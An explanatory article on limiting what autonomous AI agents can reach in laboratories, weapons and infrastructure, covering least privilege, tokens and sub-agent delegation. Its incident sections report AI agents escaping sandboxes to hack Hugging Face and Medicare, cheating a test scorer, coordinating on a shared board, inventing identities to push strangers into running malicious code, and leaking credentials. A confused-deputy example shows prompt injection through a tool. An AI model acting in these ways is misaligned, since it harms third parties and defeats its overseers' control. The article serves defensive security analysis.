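# Access restrictions on autonomous AI agents in laboratories, weapons systems and critical infrastructure

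## Agents, access and the three settings

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting through other programs without a person directing each step. An access restriction limits what an agent can reach or do. It might confine the agent to reading a database, keep it off the open internet, or hold a valve shut regardless of any command. Security staff have long placed similar limits on employees and ordinary software, and engineers have built them into machinery. Agents bring the two fields together because they can turn an instruction typed in plain English into the movement of a robot arm.

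### What an agent consists of

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM can write a request to open a file or send an email, but other software has to carry it out. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote with five partner agencies, lists the components around the model: tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning workflow. A tool is a program or interface that the agent can call, such as a database query, a browser or the driver for a laboratory instrument. Memory carries notes and earlier results from one step to the next. The planner breaks the task into steps and chooses which tools to call and in what order; it is usually the LLM itself, running in a loop. Some agents also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the job.

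*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) adds credentials to the list. A credential is the key, token or password by which an agent proves its identity and uses its permissions. A permission is a recorded right for a given identity to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as reading a table or restarting a server. In a building with electronic locks, the credential would be the key card and the permissions would be the lock system's records of which doors the card opens. An agent can get its authority either from a user, who delegates some of their own so that the agent acts on their behalf, or from the organisation, which gives the agent its own identity and permissions.

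Government definitions are similar. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that make decisions and take actions to pursue complex goals with limited human supervision. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI agent", where SI stands for Super Intelligence, for what the draft called an "AI agent".

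### From instruction to effect

Suppose a biologist types, "Find the cultures that failed last week and rerun them at 37 degrees." The laboratory's agent has one tool that queries the sample database and another that controls an incubator.

The software around the model sends it the instruction and a list of available tools. The model produces a tool call, which consists of the database tool's name and arguments (a date range, a status of "failed"). At this stage nothing has happened outside the computer's memory. Many systems format such calls according to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for how agents find and call tools. The protocol relies on OAuth, an older standard for issuing tokens that carry limited rights.

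Next the tool attaches a credential and sends the query to the database. In a careful design, the model never handles that credential. *Agyn* (2026), for example, describes an open-source platform for running agents that keeps secrets out of the container (a walled-off compartment of the computer) that drives the model. The platform places each secret only in the container that needs it, typically the tool's. The database then checks whether the credential's identity may read the table and, if so, returns the rows.

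Those rows join the text the model works from, and the model produces another call. The loop may run many times before the task ends. Anything else the agent reads also enters that text, including any instructions an outsider has hidden in it for the agent to follow. Hiding instructions this way is known as prompt injection.

In its second call, the agent instructs the incubator to set chamber four to 37 degrees. The driver translates this into a command that the instrument accepts, the controller inside switches on a heating element, and the chamber warms. This last step is physical actuation, in which a command changes something material. The agent then reports to the biologist.

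A limit can sit at three places on this path.

- **The permission.** The laboratory can let the agent's identity read the culture table but not edit it, and run chambers one to six but not the chamber that holds a colleague's samples.
- **The tool.** The laboratory can leave the incubator driver off the agent's list altogether, or write the driver so that it rejects any temperature above 40 degrees.
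- **The actuator.** A thermal cutout inside the incubator can break the heating circuit at a fixed temperature, no matter who or what sent the command. Devices like this are interlocks.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates two things that are easily confused, the tools an agent can call and the actions it is authorised to take. A coding example from Parkinson and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. A programmer connects an assistant to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, using an older type of access token with broad scope. The assistant then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the programmer can access. To summarise one project's open issues, it needs two read-only tools on that project.

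Hiding the other tools would help, but the token would still grant the same access. If the agent could also run its own commands and obtain the token, it could still write to every project. For this reason Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the system to do at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. An access restriction has to reduce this authority, and a tool list can be a poor measure of it.

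Permission for one step of a task does not automatically cover the next. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It needs one permission to read the records, a second to share the draft with another agent for review, a third if it sends the data to an outside service for processing, and a fourth to deliver the finished report to someone outside the organisation.

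### Least privilege, privileged access and the point of enforcement

Least privilege is the rule that an identity gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so it includes agents. The idea goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), organisations settled for a coarser approach, a bundle of permissions for each job role, because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so in principle software could work out the permissions afresh each time.

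*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule of "only the access its task needs" at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool it has picked, what arguments go into the call, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. The biologist's agent could pass at the first two levels, because its task and its current step both require the incubator driver, but fail at the third by naming the wrong chamber.

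Two difficulties remain even with all five levels in place. The first is how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions the deployer cannot fully predict, a question that Booth and colleagues raise in their draft and leave open for comment. The second is that a reviewer who checks permissions one at a time may miss problems that arise when they are combined. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's request to read it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes permissions similar to those that phone apps must request, with a check at each tool call, but reports that such fine-grained control is still uncommon in agents.

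In computing, NIST's glossary defines a *privileged user* as someone authorised, and therefore trusted, to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not. A broader definition is more useful where computers run machinery or guard hazardous stocks. There, privileged access lets its holder change or stop a critical system, or handle dangerous material. Changing the temperature at which a turbine automatically shuts down would count as privileged access, but reading the turbine's temperature would not.

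Organisations wrote their conditions for this kind of access with people in mind. NIST's entry for *privileged access account holder* includes additional training and a signed acceptable-use policy. NCSC Ireland's *Securing Operational Technology* tells administrators never to browse the internet or read email from a privileged account. Signing a policy does not bind an agent, and an agent's owner often wants it to read web pages and email.

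A policy enforcement point applies access rules to an agent. It is a component outside the agent that checks each request and allows or refuses it. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a general design for networks in which no user or device is trusted by default, divides this work between two components. A policy decision point decides whether the rules allow the request, and the enforcement point opens or closes the connection accordingly. In this design, requests can come from software as well as people, and the resources that need protection include actuators.

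An enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its position in the flow of traffic, so NIST advises placing it as close to the resource as possible. NIST compares the problem to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted throughout the boarding area. If a laboratory's only checkpoint is at the edge of its network, an agent that gets through can send commands to every instrument inside. A checkpoint directly in front of an incubator covers every command the incubator receives.

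Operational technology (OT) lies beyond that last checkpoint. It consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power generation or water treatment. NIST's definition, reproduced in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes building management systems and the devices that control physical entry. A laboratory's ventilation and door locks are therefore OT, as are a power station's turbine controls. Engineers often classify such equipment using the Purdue Model, which divides industrial networks into levels, with sensors and actuators at level 0 and office systems at levels 4 and 5. CISA places most uses of LLMs in the office levels, where they sometimes work on data exported from lower levels.

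### Access and capability

A model's capability is what it could accomplish if it had the means, and its access is the means it has. People who worry about dangerous uses of AI propose limits on both, along with two other kinds of limit that often go by similar names. The fear that an agent in a biology laboratory will help make a dangerous virus can illustrate how the four kinds differ.

A laboratory restricts an AI agent's access when it declines to give the agent a credential for the DNA synthesiser. The model keeps the same knowledge and the same user, but the agent cannot place an order. Three other measures are not access restrictions. The model's developer could leave virology papers out of the training data, which would limit the model's capability by reducing what it knows. The developer could instead train the model to refuse requests about dangerous viruses. This changes how the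 model tends to respond, but the knowledge may well remain, and a request in unexpected wording may still get an answer. The vendor could also sell the service only to institutions it has vetted. This limits who may use the model, but not what an agent can reach when working for a vetted scientist.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* concludes from this difference that withholding credentials should continue to protect systems as agents become more capable, because no agent can misuse a credential that was never issued, however well it reasons. That logic is sound for the credential itself but weaker for the synthesiser, because an agent might find a colleague's password in a shared folder or get a purchasing system to place the order. A more capable agent will probably be better at finding such routes, so withholding the credential protects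 the synthesiser only to the extent that someone has found and closed them.

The two ideas also overlap because tools add to what an agent can do. A model that can run code and search the web will solve problems that it could not solve without those tools. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends that developers evaluate agents under different combinations of tools and resource access. Tests of a model by itself do not establish what an agent built on it can do once a laboratory or utility connects the agent to its systems.

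### Why laboratories, weapons and infrastructure belong together

In laboratories, weapons systems and critical infrastructure, a wrong command can cause large-scale physical harm that is hard or impossible to undo. Nobody can return a released pathogen to its freezer or recall a fired shell, and a large transformer that burns out may take many months to replace. In most offices, by contrast, the worst thing an agent can do is lose, leak or corrupt information, or spend money. That can be very bad, but a company can often restore its files from a backup. CISA's explanation of safety gives examples across these settings, from systems that deliver biological or chemical agents to the controls of dams and wastewater plants. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe AI agents as increasingly operating across critical infrastructure and defence.

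The grouping depends more on which operations an agent can affect than on which organization uses it. An agent that drafts a water company's newsletter poses about the same risk as one that drafts a bakery's, as long as its permissions give it no direct or indirect way to control the pumps.

The three settings otherwise have little in common. Laboratories belong to universities, hospitals, companies and government institutes. In a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments that outside customers order remotely, the customer who instructs the agent may never meet the robots' owners. Armed forces own most weapons systems, though contractors write much of the software. Private companies and public bodies both own infrastructure, in a mix that varies by country and often by town.

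The speed of events varies as much within each setting as between settings. In a laboratory, a robot arm moves in seconds but a cell culture grows over days, so there is usually time for a person to review what the agent proposes. In critical infrastructure, protective equipment on an electricity grid has to disconnect a fault in a fraction of a second, while a reservoir takes hours to fill. Military staff may plan a strike over days, but the crew of a ship under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control of a plant, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

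Who oversees a system depends partly on who owns it. In laboratories, oversight tends to focus on materials. The institution's biosafety committee, the funder, and the authorities for health, agriculture or workplace safety are generally more concerned with what the laboratory stores than with what software controls access to it. In many countries, electricity, water and nuclear power each have their own regulators, which can set rules for the companies that run the plants. The state that owns a weapons system usually also reviews it, and no outside regulator has the kind of authority over an army that one has over a power company.

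## The argument for limiting what agents can reach

The case for access restrictions rests on four premises.

1. An agent can do physical harm only through some path of action.
2. Present agents sometimes act outside the scope that their operators assigned.
3. People can observe and enforce an agent's access more easily than its capability or its intent.
4. Restriction costs less than the harm it averts.

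If all four are true, the operator of a pathogen laboratory or a power station has reason to limit its agents' access now, without waiting for researchers to agree on how capable or trustworthy those agents are. Agents overstepped their authority in 2026, which supports the argument. But some of them did so by getting through the kind of boundary the argument recommends, which is its weakest point.

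### Harm needs a path

A model can overheat an incubator only if every link between them works: the tool call, the credential, the driver and the controller. The operator can therefore limit what an agent does by listing the routes by which commands reach the equipment and deciding which to leave open, without having to predict every plan the agent might form.

An agent can also reach systems through people. Even without credentials, it can tell a technician that an alarm is false and safe to override, and the technician has the physical access to do so. This could happen without malice if the agent were confident but mistaken.

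The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a deliberate case of this in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent in one of its tests invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. It also sent strangers messages and files to persuade them to run such code. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious opened the code only in an isolated environment.

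The objection has a straightforward answer when the people are strangers, because contacting them takes an account and an outgoing connection, and an operator can withhold both. (AISI had left the internet open on purpose.) It is harder to answer when the agent advises its own user, because advice is often the reason for having the agent, and no access restriction can block it without removing the product. But the user can refuse the advice, and a technician who follows bad advice is still limited by a technician's permissions and the incubator's thermal cutout.

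The premise holds if "path" includes people, but access restrictions cover only some paths. They don't stop a chemist from following an agent's instructions at his own bench with his own materials. Protection in that case depends on what information the model contains and what it will output.

### Agents do overstep

The largest of the 2026 cases is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the developer's account. OpenAI was running hacking tests on several models, chiefly an unreleased one, in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. By 8 July the agents had a shared message board and a way onto the internet. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited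 private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Staff discovered the activity that day after a security alert.

Three outside researchers then investigated the agents' behaviour in a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title, about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

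The attack was pointless even on those terms. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the answers they needed, and that its scorer did not make the extra check they thought it might make. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI attributes the episode to cheating for reward, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. The METR and Redwood researchers did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the compromise, so public knowledge of both rests mainly on OpenAI's account.

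The disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and identifies six, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In four of the runs, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of one company's live data. In another, code that a model had published ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them, at a security company, to gain further access. In the remaining run, a model compromised a company's web application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

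Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests left the internet available. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the facts behind it are plausible. It had asked the models to break in and set no limits on where they could look. Even so, one of the three models kept attacking after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real.

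AISI's tests produced a higher rate. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, though it judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on someone's vigilance.

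Ten runs in 122 is about one in twelve, while six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The difference comes more from the tests than from the models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking, and in several of its runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent at a hospital or a water company would overstep its limits.

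In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says this was part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from another health body, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

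An OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare web portal may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI had noted the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

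All four cases come from developers' or evaluators' own testing, without the full set of safeguards that customers get, so they may not reflect ordinary use. The developers offer some support for this doubt. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what it found. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

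Cases from ordinary use exist, but they are smaller and the public knows less about them. In an August 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. In a more damaging case, a coding agent deleted company data at PocketOS, a software firm.

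The evidence is sufficient to support the premise, which is limited to "sometimes". The Medicare and gym cases are important despite their small consequences because neither agent had been told to hack anything. Each was doing an everyday errand, met an obstacle and got around it. Agents in laboratories and power stations will meet obstacles too. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came from ChatGPT's own software, which a utility that builds its own agent may well not use. However, none of the agents in these cases controlled physical equipment, so applying the premise to a pump or a centrifuge remains an inference.

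### Whether access is easier to see and enforce

In an opinion piece for the progressive news site Common Dreams, Gleb Tsipursky argues that lawmakers should regulate what agents are allowed to do as well as how intelligent they are. He is responding to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. He wants Congress to add safeguards that scale with an agent's authority, meaning powers such as holding credentials, running code, reaching a network or spending money. Software that summarises memos would face light rules. An agent that can log in to live systems or change infrastructure would need isolation, limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, strict logs, rate limits and a reliable way to shut it down.

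Tsipursky's *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys* gives a practical reason for limiting what agents can reach. Developers can argue for years about whether a model has reached human level, but authority is "easier to observe" because a system either can or cannot reach a protected database. It proposes that companies set an "authority budget", the most power an agent may exercise without a person's approval. An agent that manages a telecoms network might read measurements and recommend changes, but would need approval to alter routing or reset credentials.

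He is a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, and he offers these ideas as opinion, without data on whether such rules work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* gives a more scholarly version of the reasoning in its case for withholding credentials.

The 2026 investigations support Tsipursky, at least on intent. AISI had its agents' transcripts and still could not be certain when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic found a run in which Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its code would be a real attack if the internet were real, but went on to conclude that it was in a simulation. An employee of Hugging Face, the victim of the largest intrusion, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". To establish why agents misbehave, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read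 complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. A regulator is unlikely to get that much access for every agent in a hospital.

Capability is also hard to measure. Measuring it is AISI's job, yet AISI did not anticipate the extent and severity of its own agents' actions. Access is easier to check, because an engineer can test whether a machine has an open route to the internet by trying to open a connection.

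But someone has to try, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner noticed the open connection until late July, about three months after the earliest incidents. At OpenAI, an internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognize its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on. These failures of attention do not refute the premise, and better routines can fix them.

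The Hugging Face case does more damage. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox. The sandbox had one permitted connection, to an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents got out through flaws in it that nobody had known about. The Medicare portal also had a boundary, and it also failed: the system refused the agent's requests until the agent found a way round. (The other two cases are weaker evidence. Anthropic's models walked through an open door. AISI's sandbox held, but no agent tried to break out of it.)

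This undercuts the claim that a system either can or cannot reach a database. In June, an inspector reading OpenAI's rules would have wrongly recorded that these agents could not reach the internet. The inspector would have needed to know the agents' effective authority, which Parkinson and colleagues use to mean everything an agent can cause a system to do. That includes whatever it can do through flaws that nobody has found yet. Tsipursky partly concedes this when he writes that agents can combine credentials and tools into more authority than any single permission suggests. The better an agent is at finding flaws, the less a list of permissions reveals about its reach. To that extent, observing access requires measuring capability, which the premise was meant to avoid.

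A defender of the premise can still argue that a boundary is useful even when it fails, because it makes a violation recognisable. AISI's staff caught their agent because data was leaving a system by an unusual channel, and they had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's staff noticed unusual use of credentials. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company made that claim after studying the incident closely, so it probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked.

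Another answer is that boundaries differ in strength. The boundary that failed at OpenAI depended on complicated software with a connection on each side. OpenAI is now building its networks so that compromising a single service is not enough to reach the internet. A machine with no outside connection gives an agent less to exploit, and a mechanical interlock gives it less still, because no message can alter a mechanical stop.

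Neither answer fully restores the premise. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A fair restatement would be that access is easier to observe and control than intent, but that this advantage shrinks as agents improve, and shrinks fastest where the boundary is software.

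### What restriction costs

OpenAI's response to the intrusion shows that restriction can be expensive. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Tests without internet access may also understate what a model can do. AISI gives its agents access because a human attacker would have it.

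The harms recorded so far look modest by comparison. They include several hundred rows of one company's data, some aggregate health statistics and a person's place on a gym's waiting list. The Hugging Face intrusion was more serious, but a sceptic could still conclude that the known damage does not justify restricting agents everywhere.

The sceptic may be right that restricting agents everywhere is not worthwhile. A restriction is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the expected number of harmful actions a year without the restriction, *r* is the share of them it prevents, *H* is the harm each one does, and *C* is the restriction's yearly cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent performs 1,000 tasks a year and one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, so that *p* is 0.1, and that the restriction prevents half of these. In an office where the typical damage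 is $20,000, the restriction is worth $1,000 a year. At a plant where the typical damage is $50 million, it is worth $2.5 million a year. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for ordinary deployments, but the difference in *H* is so large that the case for the restriction at the plant holds even if *p* is well below 0.1.

The formula does not account for who bears the burden of restriction and who suffers the harm. Restricting an agent burdens its owner, while the 2026 harms fell largely on others: Hugging Face, Services Australia, three organisations with no part in Anthropic's tests, and a stranger on a waiting list. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. An owner who counts only its own losses will restrict its agent too little, which is an argument for binding rules even if every owner is sensible.

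Defence against cyberattack is a harder case because restrictions can cause harm. ASD points out that AI can help defenders with analysis, prioritisation and decisions. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. A defensive agent that waits overnight for approval could lose most of that time. The sensible response is to restrict specific operations, so that an agent can read logs and rank threats at full speed but has no permission to shut anything down. This helps less when the defence requires shutting something down.

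The remaining objection is that rivals may not restrict their agents. A utility that restricts its own agents is protected from them whether or not its competitors do the same. It is not protected from a criminal's agents, and OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A developer that withholds a model's capability is in a worse position than the utility, because it gives up the benefits while others can release an equivalent. An unrestricted power company or laboratory might run somewhat faster and cheaper than its competitors. Between armed forces, the same speed advantage could decide an engagement, so the objection remains largely valid there.

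### If boundaries hold only some of the time

If limits on access can be only partly enforced, so that *r* is well below 1, there is still a case for restriction, because preventing half of a very large harm is worth a lot. But we can no longer conclude that an agent is safe to deploy because it is restricted. At the imaginary plant, a restriction that prevents half the harm leaves an expected loss of $2.5 million a year. The owner has to weigh that loss and the cost of the restriction against what the agent earns. Where the remaining risk is the release of a pathogen, it may be better not to use the agent at all.

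Partial enforcement also affects which restrictions are worth funding. Giving an agent no physical means of performing an operation is safer than forbidding the operation in software, and a software restriction is more valuable when a person or a monitor will notice attempts to get around it.

Regulators also cannot rely on limiting an agent's permissions without assessing its capabilities, because how well the limits hold depends on the agent. Someone must test whether the current model can break them, and test again when the model changes. AISI, for example, had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as newer ones arrived.

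## Limits on permissions

An organisation can limit an agent's permissions only if its systems can distinguish the agent from the person it works for. Often they can't, because the person has given the agent their password. The organisation can instead give the agent its own identity and issue it a narrow, temporary credential for each task.

### How an agent gets and uses a permission

Before the biologist's agent starts rerunning the failed cultures, the laboratory registers it as a separate identity and gives the software that runs it a pair of cryptographic keys. The software keeps the private key secret, and the laboratory's registry stores the public one. When the software signs a message with the private key, any system with the public key can confirm that the software sent it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping such a registry and denying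 access to any agent or key not listed in it.

Next, the software requests a token from an authorisation server. The server checks which agent is making the request, on whose behalf and for what, then issues a token that records these details and an expiry time. Tokens have usually described access in broad terms, such as "write to incubators". NIST's *Back to the Future* points to a newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more specific descriptions, such as "set the temperature of chamber four".

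Ordinary tokens are bearer tokens, meaning that anyone who holds one can use it. One remedy NIST mentions, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a private key, so a thief who copies the token from a log file can't use it without the key.

The agent sends its command to the incubator with the token attached. The enforcement point in front of the incubator checks that the token is genuine, current, and valid for both chamber four and the requested operation. It has to repeat this check for every request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose operator granted broad access at start-up and never checked it again. After an attacker took over a scheduling component, the agent kept relying on the old access decisions and could call account-management functions that should have required a new check.

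The token expires when the job is done. The laboratory can also revoke it early, but how quickly that takes effect depends on how the enforcement point checks tokens. If it checks each request with a central policy decision point, revocation takes effect at the next request. If it only verifies the token's signature and expiry time, which is faster and works when the network is down, a revoked token remains usable until it expires. This is one reason to issue tokens that last minutes instead of months. Revocation also does not undo commands that the incubator has already accepted, so the chamber stays at the temperature the agent last set.

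### Agents on borrowed accounts

NIST reports that people now commonly give agents their personal or work credentials, which is the quickest way to get an agent running. Installing an agent on a biologist's computer, under the biologist's account, has much the same effect, because the agent can do everything the biologist can do and the logs show the biologist's name whether the biologist or the agent acted. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues that an agent does not have to inherit all of its user's authority.

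The cloud provider AWS also places shared keys and reused roles at the lowest level of a maturity scale in its documentation. At the next level, each agent has a dedicated role, though its permissions still commonly drift away from what it needs.

An agent that holds its user's credentials can disclose them. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta in which researchers asked one agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it typed its entire store of passwords, keys and tokens into a visible field. Another agent gave the researchers a token and only afterwards warned them to revoke it. Okta sells identity software and profits if companies conclude that they need better products. These few episodes show that an agent can disclose a credential without anyone asking for it, but they don't establish how often this happens.

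The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to limit access to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". All three can be counted, so we can estimate how much a narrow permission set reduces what an agent can reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the biologist's account reaches 40 resources, including tables, folders and instruments, and allows five operations on each, one that reads and four that change something. The agent uses the account through a token that lasts 90 days.

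Under the narrow set of permissions, the agent has one hour in which it can read the culture table and set the temperature of chamber four. It can read that chamber's temperature for 48 hours while the cultures grow. Adding up the hours each permission lasts gives a total in permission-hours.

| | Borrowed account | Narrow set |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 40 | 2 |
| Permissions (one operation on one resource) | 200 | 3 |
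| Longest duration | 2,160 hours | 48 hours |
| Permission-hours | 432,000 | 50 |
| Permission-hours that allow a change | 345,600 | 1 |

The narrow set is smaller by a factor of 8,640, but that doesn't make it 8,640 times safer, because one of the 200 permissions might unlock a freezer of pathogens and carry nearly all the danger. The number of hours a permission lasts is also a poor measure of some risks. A short duration protects well against someone who steals the token and tries it a month later, but poorly against an agent that makes a mistake mid-task, since the mistake may take only seconds.

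The narrow set of permissions also has a drawback, because the agent has to stop and ask for another chamber if chamber four is full. NIST warns that people who receive too many such requests start to click "allow" by reflex. The laboratory could instead let the agent use any empty chamber that the biologist has booked. This adds a few permissions but avoids most of the interruptions, so it is probably the better choice as long as no other chamber holds anything dangerous.

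### Delegation to sub-agents

The basic rule of delegation is that a delegate may never hold more permissions than its delegator. If an agent starts a sub-agent to watch the temperature overnight, for example, the sub-agent may not hold any permission that the agent lacks.

Let *U* be the set of permissions that the user holds, *A* the most that the organisation allows this agent, and *T* what the task requires. The agent should receive only the permissions that appear in all three:

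*G* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

The sub-agent's set of permissions, *G*₁, must be a subset of *G* and expire no later than *G* does. If the sub-agent starts another, the same rule applies, so *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁ ⊆ *G*. No agent in a chain of any length has a permission that the user lacked.

To enforce this, the agent should ask the authorisation server for a narrower token instead of passing on its own. The server can refuse if the request exceeds the agent's own permissions. NIST describes work on Transaction Tokens, a specification for carrying this information along a chain of people and agents so that authority shrinks with each handover. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They want every delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, which would let an investigator trace the sub-agent's action back to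 the biologist.

Requiring each agent to delegate only a proper subset of its own permissions does not stop a sub-agent from combining permissions from different agents. For example, one agent might let a sub-agent read confidential results while another lets the same sub-agent send email outside the laboratory. The sub-agent could then email the results to an outsider, which neither delegating agent could do. The laboratory can prevent this by starting a separate sub-agent for each job, with its own token and no shared memory.

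### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manipulates into using its authority for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance illustrate this with an imaginary AI procurement agent in their May 2026 guidance.

An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert sounds, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the name of a trusted agent.

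The payment system in this story works as designed. It confirms that the procurement agent may approve payments but doesn't check who wanted the payment. In the notation above, it checks *A* but not *U* or *T*.

Checking the user's own rights is enough in some cases. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent installs software updates and can write anywhere on the company's devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the system had also checked the insider's rights, it would have refused to delete the logs.

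The procurement case is harder because the attacker's instructions arrive through a tool. The agent is still officially working for a finance manager who may approve payments, so checking *U* changes nothing. The task limit might help if the agent's current job is to answer a supplier's question about delivery dates, because its token shouldn't cover payments. But if the job is to approve this month's invoices, approving a false invoice falls within all three sets. Permissions can't separate a good payment from a bad one of the same kind, so the organisation would need another safeguard, such as a spending cap or an independent check against the original order.

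### Low-risk tasks only

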